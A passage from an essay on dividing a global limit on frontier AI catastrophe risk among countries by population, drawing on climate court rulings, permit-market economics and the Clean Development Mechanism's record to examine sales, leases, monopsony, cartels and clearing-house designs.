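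The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in 2024, in a case brought by older Swiss women. Switzerland argued that there was no established method for setting a national carbon budget. The court cited an estimate, based on equal emissions per person, that Switzerland would use up its remaining share by about 2034 even with its planned cuts. It ruled that Switzerland had violated human rights, partly because it had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit.

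In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate. It said each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and together the pledges must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. The court treated equity as a guide to these duties but did not adopt equal shares or any other formula. Its opinion is not binding, though national courts can rely on it.

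In these rulings, judges used population to decide whether their own country, or one under their jurisdiction, was doing enough. None of the rulings gave people in India or Nigeria a right to sell their unused emissions to Germany or Switzerland. A government can accept this use of population much more easily than a rule that makes it pay other countries.

### Which obstacles would return for AI

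Opposition from the United States would be a bigger obstacle to equal shares for AI risk than it was for carbon. When the Centre for Policy Research wrote its brief, the United States had 4 per cent of the world's population and produced 23 per cent of the world's emissions, about six times its equal share. In the example with 1,000 risk units, the United States uses 17 times its equal share. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect without the United States, but an AI agreement without it would leave out most of the risk.

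Most seller states would also have less bargaining power than developing countries had in climate talks. The Byrd–Hagel resolution stated that developing countries' emissions were expected to overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015, so rich countries had a reason to want them in an agreement. An equal share was partly a way to secure their cooperation. The state with 200 million people and no frontier developer has no large future risk it could offer to forgo. China does, so the United States might make a deal with China and ignore everyone else.

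The fear that a cap would hold back development is stronger for carbon than for AI, because poor countries need power stations far more than they need frontier models. They might still worry, as Khor did about carbon, that a cap would lock in the advantage of countries that had already developed the technology. The dispute over historical debt should also be smaller for AI, because past AI risks do not build up as emissions do.

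China went from a possible seller of emission rights to a definite buyer in about two decades. With AI risk, China could be a seller or a buyer from the first day, depending on how the regulator measures risk. An alliance of seller states that relied on China could therefore break up over that technical decision.

Enforcement would be at least as hard. A country that exceeds its carbon budget can compensate later by cutting more or paying, but no penalty could be enforced after an extinction, so inspectors would have to stop violations before they happened. Courts could not easily help as they have with climate change. The German judges could compare national law with a population share because scientists had converted a temperature limit into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and nobody can yet do the same for a limit on AI risk.

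## Selling and leasing shares when few states buy

In the example with 1,000 risk units, the United States would have to buy or lease most of the units it uses from states with little or no frontier AI. Those states' earnings would depend partly on their contracts, but much more on how many buyers competed for their units.

### Sales, leases and safety conditions

A share is a lasting right to a percentage of the world allowance, and it brings its owner new units every year. Assuming that a government may transfer this right at all, the state with 200 million people could do so in three ways:

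- In an outright sale, it gives up the share permanently, and the buyer receives the state's 25 units every year from then on.
- In a lease for one period, it transfers only that year's units and keeps the share.
- In a conditional lease, it can also take back unused units if the developer breaks agreed safety rules, for example by skipping a test for dangerous capabilities.

After an outright sale, only the buyer state is responsible for the risk. It must hold enough units and stop any work that exceeds them. The seller can no longer influence how developers use the units, even if the developers turn out to be reckless.

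A lease lets the owner reconsider every year. Chichilnisky and Heal (2000), in *Environmental Markets*, expected some countries to be uneasy about selling emission rights that they might need once they were more industrialised. They suggested that a country could deposit its spare permits in an international bank for, say, five years and earn interest. Collinge and Oates (1982), in *Efficiency in pollution control in the short and long runs*, had already proposed permits that polluters would rent. A government that hopes to have its own frontier developers in ten years might likewise prefer to lease its share, because it may need the share later.

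Leasing AI units differs from lending carbon permits, which the borrower can later replace with other permits. Once a country has used leased units to run a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, it cannot undo that risk, so the owner gets back only the units for later years.

The tenant state is responsible for the risk during a lease, and it should also be responsible for any later risk that the lease made possible. Suppose a developer uses 25 leased units to train a model, and running the model then creates a hazard of 5 units a year. The tenant state would need 5 units in every later year or have to switch the model off. If the treaty instead charged those units to the owner, the state with 200 million people, that state would lose a fifth of its share to a model it does not control.

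Under a conditional lease, the tenant still answers for the risk, but the owner has to act if the tenant breaks the rules, and acting late may achieve little. If the hazard builds up evenly and the owner ends a one-year lease after six months, it recovers 12.5 of its 25 units. But if the developer took its most dangerous training step in the first month, the owner may recover almost nothing. Inspectors would therefore have to check the lease conditions before and after each dangerous step.

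The owner's income could also distort its judgement. A poor government has a reason to overlook violations if ending the lease ends the rent, and a reason to invent them if it keeps the whole rent and can lease the recovered units again. An independent inspector should decide whether a violation has occurred, and the rent for the unused part of the lease could go to a common safety fund.

A common registry could stop two states from using the same unit by giving each unit a number, a year and one authorised user. A sale would move the unit to the buyer's account in a single step, while a lease would leave it in the owner's account but block the owner from using or selling it. At the end of the year, each state would hand in enough units to cover its assessed hazard, and the registry would cancel them.

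The registry would also need a rule for work that crosses borders. If a company trains a model in the United States and runs it in India, the treaty could assign the training hazard to the United States and the operating hazard to India. Without such a rule, both governments might count the same hazard, or each might leave it to the other.

### Why the first allocation may not matter

In the standard theory of permit markets, the first allocation determines who gets paid but not who uses the permits. If a unit sells for $250 million and would let a developer do work worth $300 million, the developer will keep the unit if it receives it free and buy it if another state receives it.

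Montgomery (1972) proved a result of this kind for pollution permits in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. Hahn and Stavins call it the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, and point out that it lets governments largely separate fairness from efficiency. For AI, diplomats could then divide the units by population without worrying about giving them to the wrong users.

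The result depends on competition. Montgomery started from the economist Kenneth Arrow's finding that markets could in theory control pollution if people traded a separate good for each pair of polluter and victim. But each of those markets would have only one buyer and one seller, and so no competition. A common permit that many polluters can use avoids this problem, though an AI scheme with one large buyer would bring much of it back.

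*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) models a permit market with one large firm. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) explains that the large firm first chooses how much to trade, and many small firms then trade at the resulting price. A large buyer buys too few permits because buying more raises the price of every permit it buys, and a large seller sells too few because selling more lowers the price of every permit it sells. These distortions disappear only if the large firm starts with exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market.

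Equal shares conflict with this condition. If the United States would use 750 units in a competitive market, only an allocation of 750 units would remove its market power, and that is close to grandfathering. An equal share gives it 42 units, so the fairer allocation leaves the largest buyer with the most to gain from holding down the price.

Government regulation can also keep trade from moving permits to their best use. VoxEU gives the example of regulators who discourage permit trading over worries about local pollution. With AI, American allies might refuse to sell to China, or China's partners might refuse to sell to the United States. The initial allocation would then affect which country could do frontier research, as well as who received the money.

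### The price with and without competition

Suppose an extra unit is worth $1 billion to the United States when it has none, and $1 million less for each unit it already has. The value falls because developers use their first units for the most profitable projects. For China, the value starts at $400 million and falls at the same rate. The other states hold 788 units, keep 100 for their own developers and have no use for the remaining 688. Their reservation price is $20 million a unit, enough to cover administration and overcome some political reluctance. These values are invented.

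If American and Chinese developers bid against one another, the price settles at $250 million a unit, which is what an extra unit is worth to each country when the United States has 750 units and China 150. China sells 20 of its 170 units, and the other states sell 688 for about $172 billion. The state with 200 million people earns $6.25 billion, or about $31 per citizen.

Now suppose the US government buys on behalf of all American companies, and China agrees not to buy. The other states have no other buyer, so the United States can offer just over $20 million a unit. They still sell all 688 units but earn only about $14 billion. The state with 200 million people gets $500 million, or $2.50 per citizen. The United States can also buy 20 units from China, probably for about $5 billion, because the units are worth slightly more to American developers than to Chinese ones.

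The table compares these two cases with two others. It covers only sales by states other than the United States and China.

| | Units sold | Price per unit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing buyers | 688 | $250 million | $172 billion |
| One buyer, same reservation price for every unit | 688 | $20 million | $14 billion |
| One buyer, rising reservation prices | 543 | $197 million | $107 billion |
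| Sellers' cartel, competing buyers | 594 | $297 million | $176 billion |

In the second row, the United States still buys 688 units because it would gain nothing by buying fewer. Each unit costs $20 million however many it buys, and even the last is worth at least $250 million to American developers. The sellers would rather have $20 million than an unused unit. Frontier research goes ahead as it would in a competitive market, but about $158 billion stays in the United States instead of going to the sellers.

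The third row is closer to the textbook case of a single buyer. Here the lowest price a seller will accept rises steadily from almost nothing for the first unit to $250 million for the 688th, and the United States again buys China's 20 units separately. To buy one more unit from the other sellers, it has to raise the price it pays for all of their units. It therefore stops at 543, although the next unit would be worth about $395 million to its developers and the seller would accept about $197 million.

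Economists would count the 145 missing sales as a loss, since both sides could have gained from them. With AI, though, everyone else may benefit if those units stay unused, because the total risk is lower. Real sellers would probably fall between the two cases. Some governments would sell for very little, while others would want a high price or refuse to sell.

Having several American companies in the market would not guarantee competition. Montero notes that a government can hold down the international price of carbon permits through domestic policies, such as subsidies that reduce its companies' need for permits. The United States could get a similar result by taxing its companies $230 million for every unit they bought. A company willing to spend $250 million per unit, including the tax, would then offer a foreign seller at most $20 million. The US Treasury would collect the $158 billion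 if China's developers faced a similar tax or stayed out of the market.

### Collusion, cartels and holdouts

The United States can keep the price at $20 million only if China agrees. At that price China would want 380 units, 210 more than its share, so sellers could get the two countries to bid against each other. An agreement would save the United States about $158 billion a year compared with a competitive market, so it could pay China $50 billion a year not to bid and still save more than $100 billion.

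Military and commercial rivalry would make such a deal harder to keep, since each country would worry about the other's progress. But the two governments would already have to cooperate to create the risk limit, and they could make a low price a condition of joining. This condition might look like a concession to get the great powers into the treaty, but it would have the same effect as a buyers' cartel.

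The sellers could respond by forming their own cartel. If they faced competing buyers, they would earn most by selling 594 units and keeping 94 back, as in the last row of the table. Their revenue would rise by only about $4 billion, partly because the higher price would lead China to sell 67 units instead of 20. The cartel would also be hard to maintain. If each member kept back the same proportion, the state with 200 million people would have about 3.4 unsold units, which it could secretly sell for about $1 billion.

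A sellers' cartel would be much more useful against a single buyer. Leaving China aside, the 688 units would raise the American total from 42 to 730 and be worth about $422 billion to the United States. The sellers would accept as little as $14 billion. Any price in between would leave both sides better off than no deal, so the price would depend on bargaining. Splitting the gain equally would mean a price of about $218 billion, but a government that urgently needed money might settle for much less.

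Bargaining between large traders can also reduce how much they trade. Montero describes a model by Malueg and Yates in which every trader can influence the price. Buyers understate what permits are worth to them, sellers ask for too much, and some worthwhile trades never happen. Montero notes that the model restricts how traders can bid, and that there would probably be many possible outcomes without those restrictions. The model therefore shows only that trade could be lost in this way.

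A single state that held out for a better price would have little power in a competitive market. Risk units are interchangeable, so the state could not block buyers the way a landowner can block a railway that has to cross a particular field. If the state with 200 million people kept its 25 units, the price per unit would rise from $250 million to $262.5 million. The state would lose $6.25 billion, while the other sellers would gain about $8 billion. In this example, even India, with 180 units, would lose money by withholding some of them. A state that held out would do so on principle, or because it expected the price to rise.

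Waiting could work better against a single buyer. Suppose one state held out while all the others sold their units to the United States for $20 million each. The remaining 25 units would still be worth about $280 million each to the United States, so it might pay the last state a much higher price than it paid the others. If all the sellers foresaw this, none would want to sell first.

Montero finds that when holders can store permits, this kind of waiting greatly reduces a large buyer's power over the price. In one example, a large buyer with no stored permits lowers the opening price by only about 4 per cent from its competitive level, while a large seller raises it by 55 per cent.

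Sellers would lose this protection if units expired at the end of the year, because a state that waited too long would have nothing to sell. Even if states could store units, sellers of AI units would take a greater risk than those in Montero's example, who expect the price to rise to a known level. Stored AI units could become almost worthless if researchers learned to build advanced AI safely.

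### What happened to Kyoto's sellers when the largest buyer left

Löschel and Zhang (2002), in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation of the Kyoto Protocol*, modelled a permit market that lost its main buyer. They used estimates of the cost of cutting emissions in 2010 for seven groups of industrialised countries. Permits would have cost about $41 per tonne of carbon if the United States had taken part, and it would have bought 63 per cent of the permits traded.

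The main sellers would have been countries of the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Their allowances were based on 1990 emissions, which gave them permits for 352 million tonnes of carbon that they did not expect to emit. After the United States withdrew, the remaining buyers needed to cut or buy permits for only 298 million tonnes, so in a competitive market the permit price would have fallen to zero. The sellers would have lost about $17.5 billion a year in earnings, after subtracting the cost of their own emission cuts.

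Löschel and Zhang then considered how sellers might limit supply:

| Sellers' behaviour without the United States | Price per tonne of carbon | Permits sold, in millions of tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | $0 | 298 |
| One dominant seller, the former Soviet Union | $36 | 188 |
| Two rival sellers | $46 | 166 |
| A cartel | $66 | 126 |

The cartel could have raised the price above the original $41, but with far fewer customers it would have earned $8.3 billion, less than half of what the sellers would have made with the United States in the market. Löschel and Zhang thought the cartel plausible because its members already met regularly at climate conferences and could save unsold permits for later. But they warned that each member would be tempted to sell more than it had agreed.

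They considered a buyers' cartel less likely, because individual companies might buy permits directly and several governments would otherwise have to coordinate. For AI, with only one or two states buying, coordination would probably be easier.

Limiting supply would also have helped the climate. In a competitive market without the United States, the remaining countries could have covered all their excess emissions with spare permits and made no real cuts. With the cartel, they would have cut emissions by 172 million tonnes of carbon. Böhringer and Löschel, in *Market power in international emissions trading*, likewise find that the sellers' market power would have ensured that the protocol had some effect. In a later paper, *Market Power and Hot Air in International Emissions Trading* (2003), they estimate that American withdrawal made the extra costs of market power larger in relative terms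 but much smaller in absolute terms.

These are model results, and most of the carbon money that reached poorer countries came from credits for individual projects instead. But the results show how much sellers can depend on one buyer. In the AI example, if the United States left and China became the only buyer, China would buy 210 units at $20 million each, and the other states would earn about $4 billion instead of $172 billion. A cartel of sellers could raise this to about $13 billion by selling 105 units at $125 million each.

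### How payments can change the right limit

Even a perfectly competitive market might not let governments separate fairness from efficiency. Chichilnisky and Heal (1994), in *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions?*, start from the fact that everyone shares the same atmosphere. Carbon trading leads countries to cut emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost the same everywhere. This minimizes the total cost in dollars, but losing a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Equalizing this cost is therefore best only if governments ignore distribution or can move money freely between countries. Otherwise, rich countries should make some of the more expensive cuts themselves.

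Chichilnisky, Heal and Starrett had reached a stronger conclusion in *International Emission Permits* (1993). A given number of permits can be divided in infinitely many ways, but in their model only a finite number of those divisions lead to an efficient outcome, where nobody could gain without someone else losing. They assume that traders cannot influence the price and that governments have no other way to move money between countries.

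The result depends on everyone sharing the same atmosphere. If one person becomes richer and another poorer, they can buy different amounts of food, but they cannot choose different amounts of carbon dioxide in the air. The amount each would pay for cleaner air still changes with income. Dividing permits differently changes people's incomes, so it can also change the total amount of pollution that is efficient. The problem can disappear in special cases, such as when income does not affect what people would pay for cleaner air.

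A low risk of AI catastrophe is also a public good, so the argument could apply to it. Suppose that for each extra $1 billion of income, people in the seller states would together pay $1 million more to remove one risk unit, while Americans would pay $0.5 million more. Moving $172 billion from the United States to the sellers would then raise the total amount people worldwide would pay to remove a unit by $86 million, while moving $14 billion would raise it by $7 million. If 1,000 units had been the right limit before the payments, it would be too high after them, and by much more in the competitive case.

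The direction of this effect is uncertain. Chichilnisky and Heal cite studies in which poorer people would give up a larger share of their income than richer people for a better environment. Nobody seems to have established whether this also holds for the risk of extinction from AI. If people's willingness to pay rose faster than their incomes, payments to poorer countries could justify a higher limit instead.

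Montgomery's point about who uses the units still holds despite this objection, because American developers in the example would still buy most of them. But the objection does mean that governments should not set the world total and treat its division as a separate question of fairness. Estimates of AI risk are so uncertain, however, that the adjustment might be too small to calculate usefully. The sellers' weak bargaining position is a much larger practical problem.

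### Auctions, price floors and a common seller

An auction open to developers from every country could help if those developers competed. Chichilnisky and Heal think a carbon market open to all companies would be more competitive than one restricted to governments, although governments would lose some control over how many permits left their country. AI units would still have few serious bidders. Bornstein and Bedi already describe frontier AI as an oligopoly, a market with a few large companies.

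An ordinary auction may not bring a competitive price, even with more bidders. In the usual design, every buyer pays the same price per unit, so each has a reason to bid less than a unit is worth to lower the price of all the units it buys. Montero cites Robert Wilson's finding that the price can be far below the competitive level even with many bidders. A large company might also skip the auction and buy from the winners afterwards for less.

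Montero's solution is for the auctioneer to return part of each bidder's payment. Each bidder ends up paying the value that its purchases take away from everyone else, so its best strategy is to bid honestly. If the United States bought all 688 units in the AI example, it would pay about $36 billion, which is what the units would have been worth to China and the sellers if the United States had not taken part. The units would go to the developers that valued them most, but the sellers would receive only about a fifth of the competitive revenue. If the United States and China bid as one, they would pay even less.

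A price floor would protect the sellers more directly. If the treaty banned transfers below $150 million a unit, a single buyer would still buy all 688 units, and the sellers would earn about $103 billion. The floor could rise to $250 million before any units went unsold. In practice, no government would know that figure, and the United States would have a strong incentive to understate what the units were worth to it.

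A price floor set too low would cost the sellers money, while one set too high would leave some units unsold. Unsold units would reduce the total risk but might lead the United States to leave the agreement. States that could not find a buyer might also offer secret discounts. For example, a buyer could pay the official price and recover part of it through a trade deal or a cut in aid.

Buyers might ask for a maximum price in return. Chichilnisky and Heal describe a system in which companies can pay a tax on emissions beyond their permits, so the price of a permit never rises above the tax. But this makes total emissions less predictable. For AI, letting states pay to exceed the limit would defeat its purpose, so any maximum price would have to apply only to units within the allowance.

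A clearing house could combine a price floor with collective bargaining. States would deposit the units they wanted to sell or lease, and only the clearing house could do so. It would charge every buyer the same price and divide the revenue in proportion to the units each state had deposited. The registry would reject private sales, so members could not undercut one another as they could in an informal cartel. Governments that objected to frontier AI could keep their units out.

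The same institution could collect payments in advance and guarantee delivery. Chichilnisky and Heal expect their proposed permit bank to have a credit standing like the World Bank's, so countries would not have to judge whether their trading partners were reliable. A common institution would also make it easier to complete a small number of complicated deals. Montero recalls a market in water pollution permits on Wisconsin's Fox River in the early 1980s, which was expected to produce large savings, but researchers have documented only one trade.

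Common terms would matter for safety as well as for money. If a small state insisted on strict conditions, developers might lease from a state with weaker ones instead. A clearing house could prevent this by putting the same inspections and grounds for ending a lease into every contract.

The institution would still have to bargain with the United States, which could threaten to leave or try to influence the institution's pricing. Sellers would be safer if the treaty fixed the price for several years before they gave up any other bargaining advantage. But if governments fixed both the number of units and their price, trade between states would serve little purpose. Governments could charge developers the same fee directly and divide the money by population, while developers competed for permission to use the units.

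## Who gained from carbon trading between rich and poor countries

Most of the money that developing countries earned from carbon trading under Kyoto came through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). It let companies and governments with emission limits meet part of them by paying for cuts in countries that had no limits. Scientific American's *Making Carbon Markets Work (extended version)* gives the example of a British company that invests in a Chinese wind farm. The process has six steps:

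1. The developer describes the wind farm in a design document.
2. It calculates a baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project. Here, these come from the coal that China would have burned to generate the same electricity.
3. The Chinese government approves the project and confirms that it contributes to the country's development.
4. An independent auditor checks the plan, and a UN board registers it.
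5. Once the wind farm is running, the developer reports how much electricity it has produced, and an auditor verifies the figures.
6. The board issues one credit for each tonne below the baseline. The British company can then emit one extra tonne for each credit it buys.

The developer has to use a calculation method that the board has approved. By 2009 there were more than 120 of these, according to C2ES's *Background note clean development mechanism* (2009).

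If the wind farm produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and coal power emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the developer earns 90,000 credits, worth €900,000 at €10 each. But if the developer would have built the wind farm without the credits, China's emissions are the same as they would have been, while the British company emits 90,000 tonnes more. A reduction that would not have happened without the credits is called additional, and most of the controversy over the CDM is about whether its reductions were additional.

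Under the Clean Development Mechanism, sellers had no emission rights of their own and had to prove that they had reduced emissions. This put the poorest countries at a disadvantage, because a country that burns little coal has few emissions to cut. If emission rights were shared equally by population, a country could sell any it didn't use without having to prove a reduction.

### Which countries received the credits

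The UN had issued 1.39 billion credits, officially called certified emission reductions (CERs), by September 2013 and 2.36 billion by the end of 2023, according to the 2013 and 2023 editions of UNFCCC's *Distribution of CERs issued by Host Party*. Factly, an Indian data journalism site, reports how the 2.17 billion credits issued by March 2022 were divided among countries. The table adds the countries' approximate populations.

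| | Part of credits | Part of world population | Credits per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Over 50% | 17% | Over 0.75 |
| India | 12.7% | 18% | 0.2 |
| South Korea | 8.6% | 0.65% | 3.6 |
| Brazil | 8% | 2.7% | 0.8 |

If the UN had divided the same credits equally among everyone in the world, each person would have received 0.27 credits. India was the second-largest seller but received less than that per person, while South Korea, which was already fairly rich, received 13 times the equal share. Every other country had less than 2 per cent of the credits.

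Africa gained least from carbon trading. In 2009, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region had 96 per cent of the projects that were operating or in preparation, according to the UN trade body UNCTAD. People had expected sub-Saharan Africa to be one of the main beneficiaries, according to a Macmillan textbook. UNFCCC's *Distribution of expected CERs from registered projects by Host Party* (2022) shows that South Africa, the continent's most industrialised country, accounted for only 1 per cent of the credits that registered projects were expected to earn each year, compared with 58.8 per cent for China. Design documents and audits cost almost as much for a small project as for a large one, so investors preferred countries with big factories and power stations.

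Many developers paid these costs and earned nothing. The UN registered about 8,000 projects, but VoxChina's *Paying to Pollute* counts just over 3,000 that went ahead and produced credits.

Banks and trading companies took part of the money by buying credits from projects in advance and reselling them to European companies with a guarantee of delivery. According to the World Bank, projects sold their credits for an average of about $17 a tonne in 2008, and traders resold them for an average of about $25. Some of that difference paid for the risk that a project would produce fewer credits than it had promised. Traders could also sell the same credit several times, so their total earnings cannot be calculated from these two prices.

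### The refrigerant factories

Some of the largest profits came from destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet about 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a factory that destroyed one tonne received about 12,000 credits, worth $120,000 at $10 each. The equipment cost only a couple of million dollars per factory, according to Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), so it could pay for itself after destroying about 17 tonnes. A large factory produced hundreds of tonnes of HFC-23 a year.

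The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that buyers would eventually pay about €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Rich countries could have paid for the destruction directly at about 2 per cent of the price of the credits. At the time, HFC-23 accounted for almost 30 per cent of the credits on the market. Its share of issued credits later exceeded 40 per cent, according to Macmillan, and all of these went to 19 factories, most of them in China and India. Wara told Marketplace that this one industry was absorbing the money that rich countries were spending on cuts in poor ones.

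Wara estimated that a factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant itself, so it had a reason to make more refrigerant just to destroy the waste. CDC Climat Research's *10 lessons from 10 years of CDM* (2012) found strong evidence that the credits encouraged this behaviour. The UN board limited the credits to factories that already existed and capped the amount of waste they could claim for. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

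China's government kept much of the money from carbon credits. Under rules from 2005, it took 65 per cent of the proceeds from HFC-23 credits, 30 per cent from projects that cut nitrous oxide, and only 2 per cent from priority projects such as renewable energy. If an HFC-23 credit sold for $10, the government received $6.50 and the factory $3.50, which was still far more than it cost to destroy the gas. The revenue went into a state fund for climate projects. The levy did not lower the price foreign buyers paid, but it moved much of the profit from a few companies to the government.

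### Whether the reductions were real

The HFC-23 projects were overpriced, but many of their reductions were real. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar measures that earned no credits. The credited projects had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued by the CDM and other programmes. Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16 per cent of these credits represented real reductions. They put the share at 68 per cent for HFC-23, 25 per cent for preventing deforestation and 11 per cent for more efficient cookstoves. They found no statistically significant reduction from wind power.

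Wind farms did so badly because developers might have built them anyway. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 wind farms in India to find out how often this happened. They looked for farms that received CDM credits but should have been more profitable, even without that income, than farms built without credits. Since developers had built the less profitable farms without credits, they would very likely have built the more profitable ones without credits too.

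By this test, at least 52 per cent of the credits approved for Indian wind farms went to projects that did not need them. The true figure could be higher, because the method catches only the clearest cases. But Calel and colleagues had to estimate profits from each farm's location and equipment, and they could have missed obstacles that made a promising site hard to develop.

*How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study for the European Commission, covered the CDM more broadly. It examined whether income from credits was large enough to influence investors and whether the approved methods overstated reductions. According to Carbon Market Watch (2017), a campaign group, the study concluded that 85 per cent of the projects, and 73 per cent of the credits that could be issued from 2013 to 2020, were unlikely to represent real and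 additional cuts. The study assessed types of project rather than measuring each one, but its conclusion agrees with the later evidence on wind power.

Some evidence supports the CDM. Huang, He and colleagues, in *Is the Clean Development Mechanism Effective for Emission Reductions?*, compared 60 host countries between 2005 and 2010 and found that CDM projects were associated with lower carbon dioxide emissions. But national figures cannot establish whether a particular wind farm would have been built without credits, and even a real cut in the host country only offsets the extra emissions that the buyer is allowed. IETA (2017), an association of emissions traders, replied to Cames and colleagues that the CDM had steadily improved and that its benefits far outweighed its shortcomings.

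The Öko-Institut, the German research group that led the study by Cames and colleagues, points out that developers know much more about their own plans than regulators do, so better rules may not be enough. The buyer has little reason to object to an exaggerated reduction, because the credit still counts in full towards its target.

### Local benefits and the collapse in prices

The CDM also had to help poorer countries develop, as UNFCCC's *Benefits of the Clean Development Mechanism 2012* (2012) explains. It's hard to say how well it did this. CDC Climat Research found mixed results, which depended largely on project type and country. Each host government decided for itself whether a project helped, without common criteria, and a government that wanted investment had little reason to be strict. A rural cookstove programme could reduce indoor smoke and save families time collecting firewood,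 while a machine that burned waste gas at a refrigerant factory brought local people very little beyond tax revenue.

The money then largely disappeared as the price of a credit fell from around €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by early 2013. Recession had reduced European emissions, companies were reaching the limit on how many foreign credits they could use, and few countries outside Europe wanted to buy them. From 2013 the European Union accepted credits from new projects only if the projects were in the least developed countries. That rule might have helped many African states, but credits were almost worthless by then.

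Development of new projects almost stopped. *Exploring the impact of environmental, social, and governance on clean development mechanism* counts 610 projects in 2010, 66 in 2014 and two in 2019. NewClimate Institute's *Impacts of the Clean Development Mechanism* (2015), which draws on a survey of 1,310 projects, found that some kept cutting emissions but stopped applying for credits. Some of these may never have needed the credits, while others needed them to pay for construction but could afford to keep running without them.

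The collapse also limited the damage from false credits. Each false credit lets a buyer emit one extra tonne, and the UN issued only 2.36 billion credits in total, fewer than a billion of them between September 2013 and the end of 2023. False credits therefore cannot have added as much as two estimates suggested. Cames and colleagues' results implied that using all the available credits could raise emissions by more than 3.5 billion tonnes between 2013 and 2020. LSE applied the Indian wind farm result to the whole CDM and suggested that it may have added 6.1 billion tonnes.

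### The market under the Paris Agreement

The CDM closes at the end of 2026. Its replacement is the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, whose basic rules governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021. Climate Focus' *The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism After COP29* (2025) describes a similar process run by a UN supervisory body, but with several stricter rules. Developers have to give 5 per cent of their credits to a fund that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change, and the registry cancels at least another 2 per cent so that trading reduces total emissions. In May 2025 the supervisory body adopted standards for measuring reductions, announced in UNFCCC's *Key Rules Agreed for Credible Climate Project Crediting under UN Carbon Market* (2025). Developers now have to set baselines below the emissions they would otherwise expect.

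Selling credits can also now make it harder for the host country to meet its own climate target. Developing countries had no targets under Kyoto, so they lost nothing by selling their reductions. Under the Paris Agreement, a country that authorises credits for use abroad can't count those reductions towards its own target, which prevents two countries from counting the same cut.

The supervisory body approved the first credits in February 2026, for a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. South Korean companies can use some of the credits in their country's carbon market. UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) puts the number of credits about 40 per cent below what the CDM would have issued. The body's chair said each credit "genuinely represents a tonne reduced". The main change was to an assumption about firewood.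 Argus Media's *UN issues first credits under Article 6.4's Pacm* (2026) reports that the share of wood assumed to come from forests that do not grow back fell from 90 to 36 per cent.

Carbon Market Watch thinks the number is still far too high. In *Out of the frying pan, into the cookstove* (2026), it estimates that the project should receive about 90,000 credits instead of almost 650,000, mainly because families often keep using their old stoves alongside the new ones. If that is right, for every seven credits Myanmar sold abroad, it would get one tonne of real reductions but have to subtract seven tonnes from its own progress, so it would need to cut another six tonnes elsewhere.

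The project also works with a ministry that Myanmar's military has controlled since the 2021 coup, according to Global Forest Coalition's *First UN Paris Agreement “High-Integrity” Carbon Credits Linked to Myanmar Junta* (2026). By October 2026, more than 130 organisations had called on the supervisory body to suspend the credits, as the coalition reports in *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026).

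Many more credits could have come from old CDM projects. But only 415 of the more than 1,500 projects that applied to move to the new market had their government's approval by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to Changemakr Asia's *Most “zombie credits” locked out of new UN carbon market*. Brazil approved nearly all of its projects, while China and India approved none, presumably partly because they would rather count the reductions towards their own targets. Fastmarkets' *Article 6.4* had estimated that these two countries could supply 438 million credits.

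The absence of China and India could leave more of the market to Africa. African projects accounted for 13 per cent of the potential emission reductions in applications recorded by the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre (2024). Without China and India, Africa's share would rise to about a quarter if other governments approved all their projects.

It is less clear who will buy. The Paris Agreement also lets governments trade reductions directly with each other, but they had completed only about a dozen trades by late 2025, according to Semafor's *COP30 has a carbon trading problem*. More agreements followed in 2026. Enerdata's *Norway plans to purchase 8.8 MtCO₂ of emission reductions from Morocco* (2026) reports that Norway plans to buy 8.8 million tonnes of reductions from Morocco. In December South Pole, a company that develops and trades carbon projects, announced deals with Switzerland, Malawi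 and Nepal, according to Sustainability Online's *South Pole announces three Article 6 carbon market agreements* (2026). Even the Moroccan purchase is tiny compared with the CDM's 2.36 billion credits.

### What would be different with shares of AI risk

Under a CDM for AI, the state with 200 million people and no frontier developer would probably earn nothing, because it would have to prove that it would otherwise have created AI risk, and nobody would believe that. States that could plausibly threaten to start a dangerous project and then accept money to stop would be the most likely to profit. Like the refrigerant factories, they could earn more by first planning to do more harm.

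Population shares avoid this problem because they need no baseline. The state would receive its 25 units whatever it had planned to do. Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people, so its governments would receive about 180 of the 1,000 units without preparing any design documents. That is a much larger share than Africa ever had of the CDM.

Assessors would still have to estimate the risk that buyers create, but the incentives would be better. In the CDM, both buyer and seller could gain from exaggerating a reduction. With AI units, the developers buying them would want low risk estimates so that they needed fewer units, while sellers would want high estimates. Sellers would therefore have a reason to challenge lenient assessors, though they might also press for estimates that were too high.

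Governments would still need expertise to get a good price. China could take 65 per cent of the HFC-23 proceeds partly because it could tell that the factories would still make a profit. A small government might not know what a risk unit is worth to an American developer, and a broker could profit from its ignorance. If brokers bought units for about a third less than the resale price, as traders did with carbon credits in 2008, the state with 200 million people would receive about $170 million a unit instead of the competitive price of $250 million. It would lose $2 billion of its $6.25 billion a year. A clearing house that sold units for every state could avoid most of this loss.

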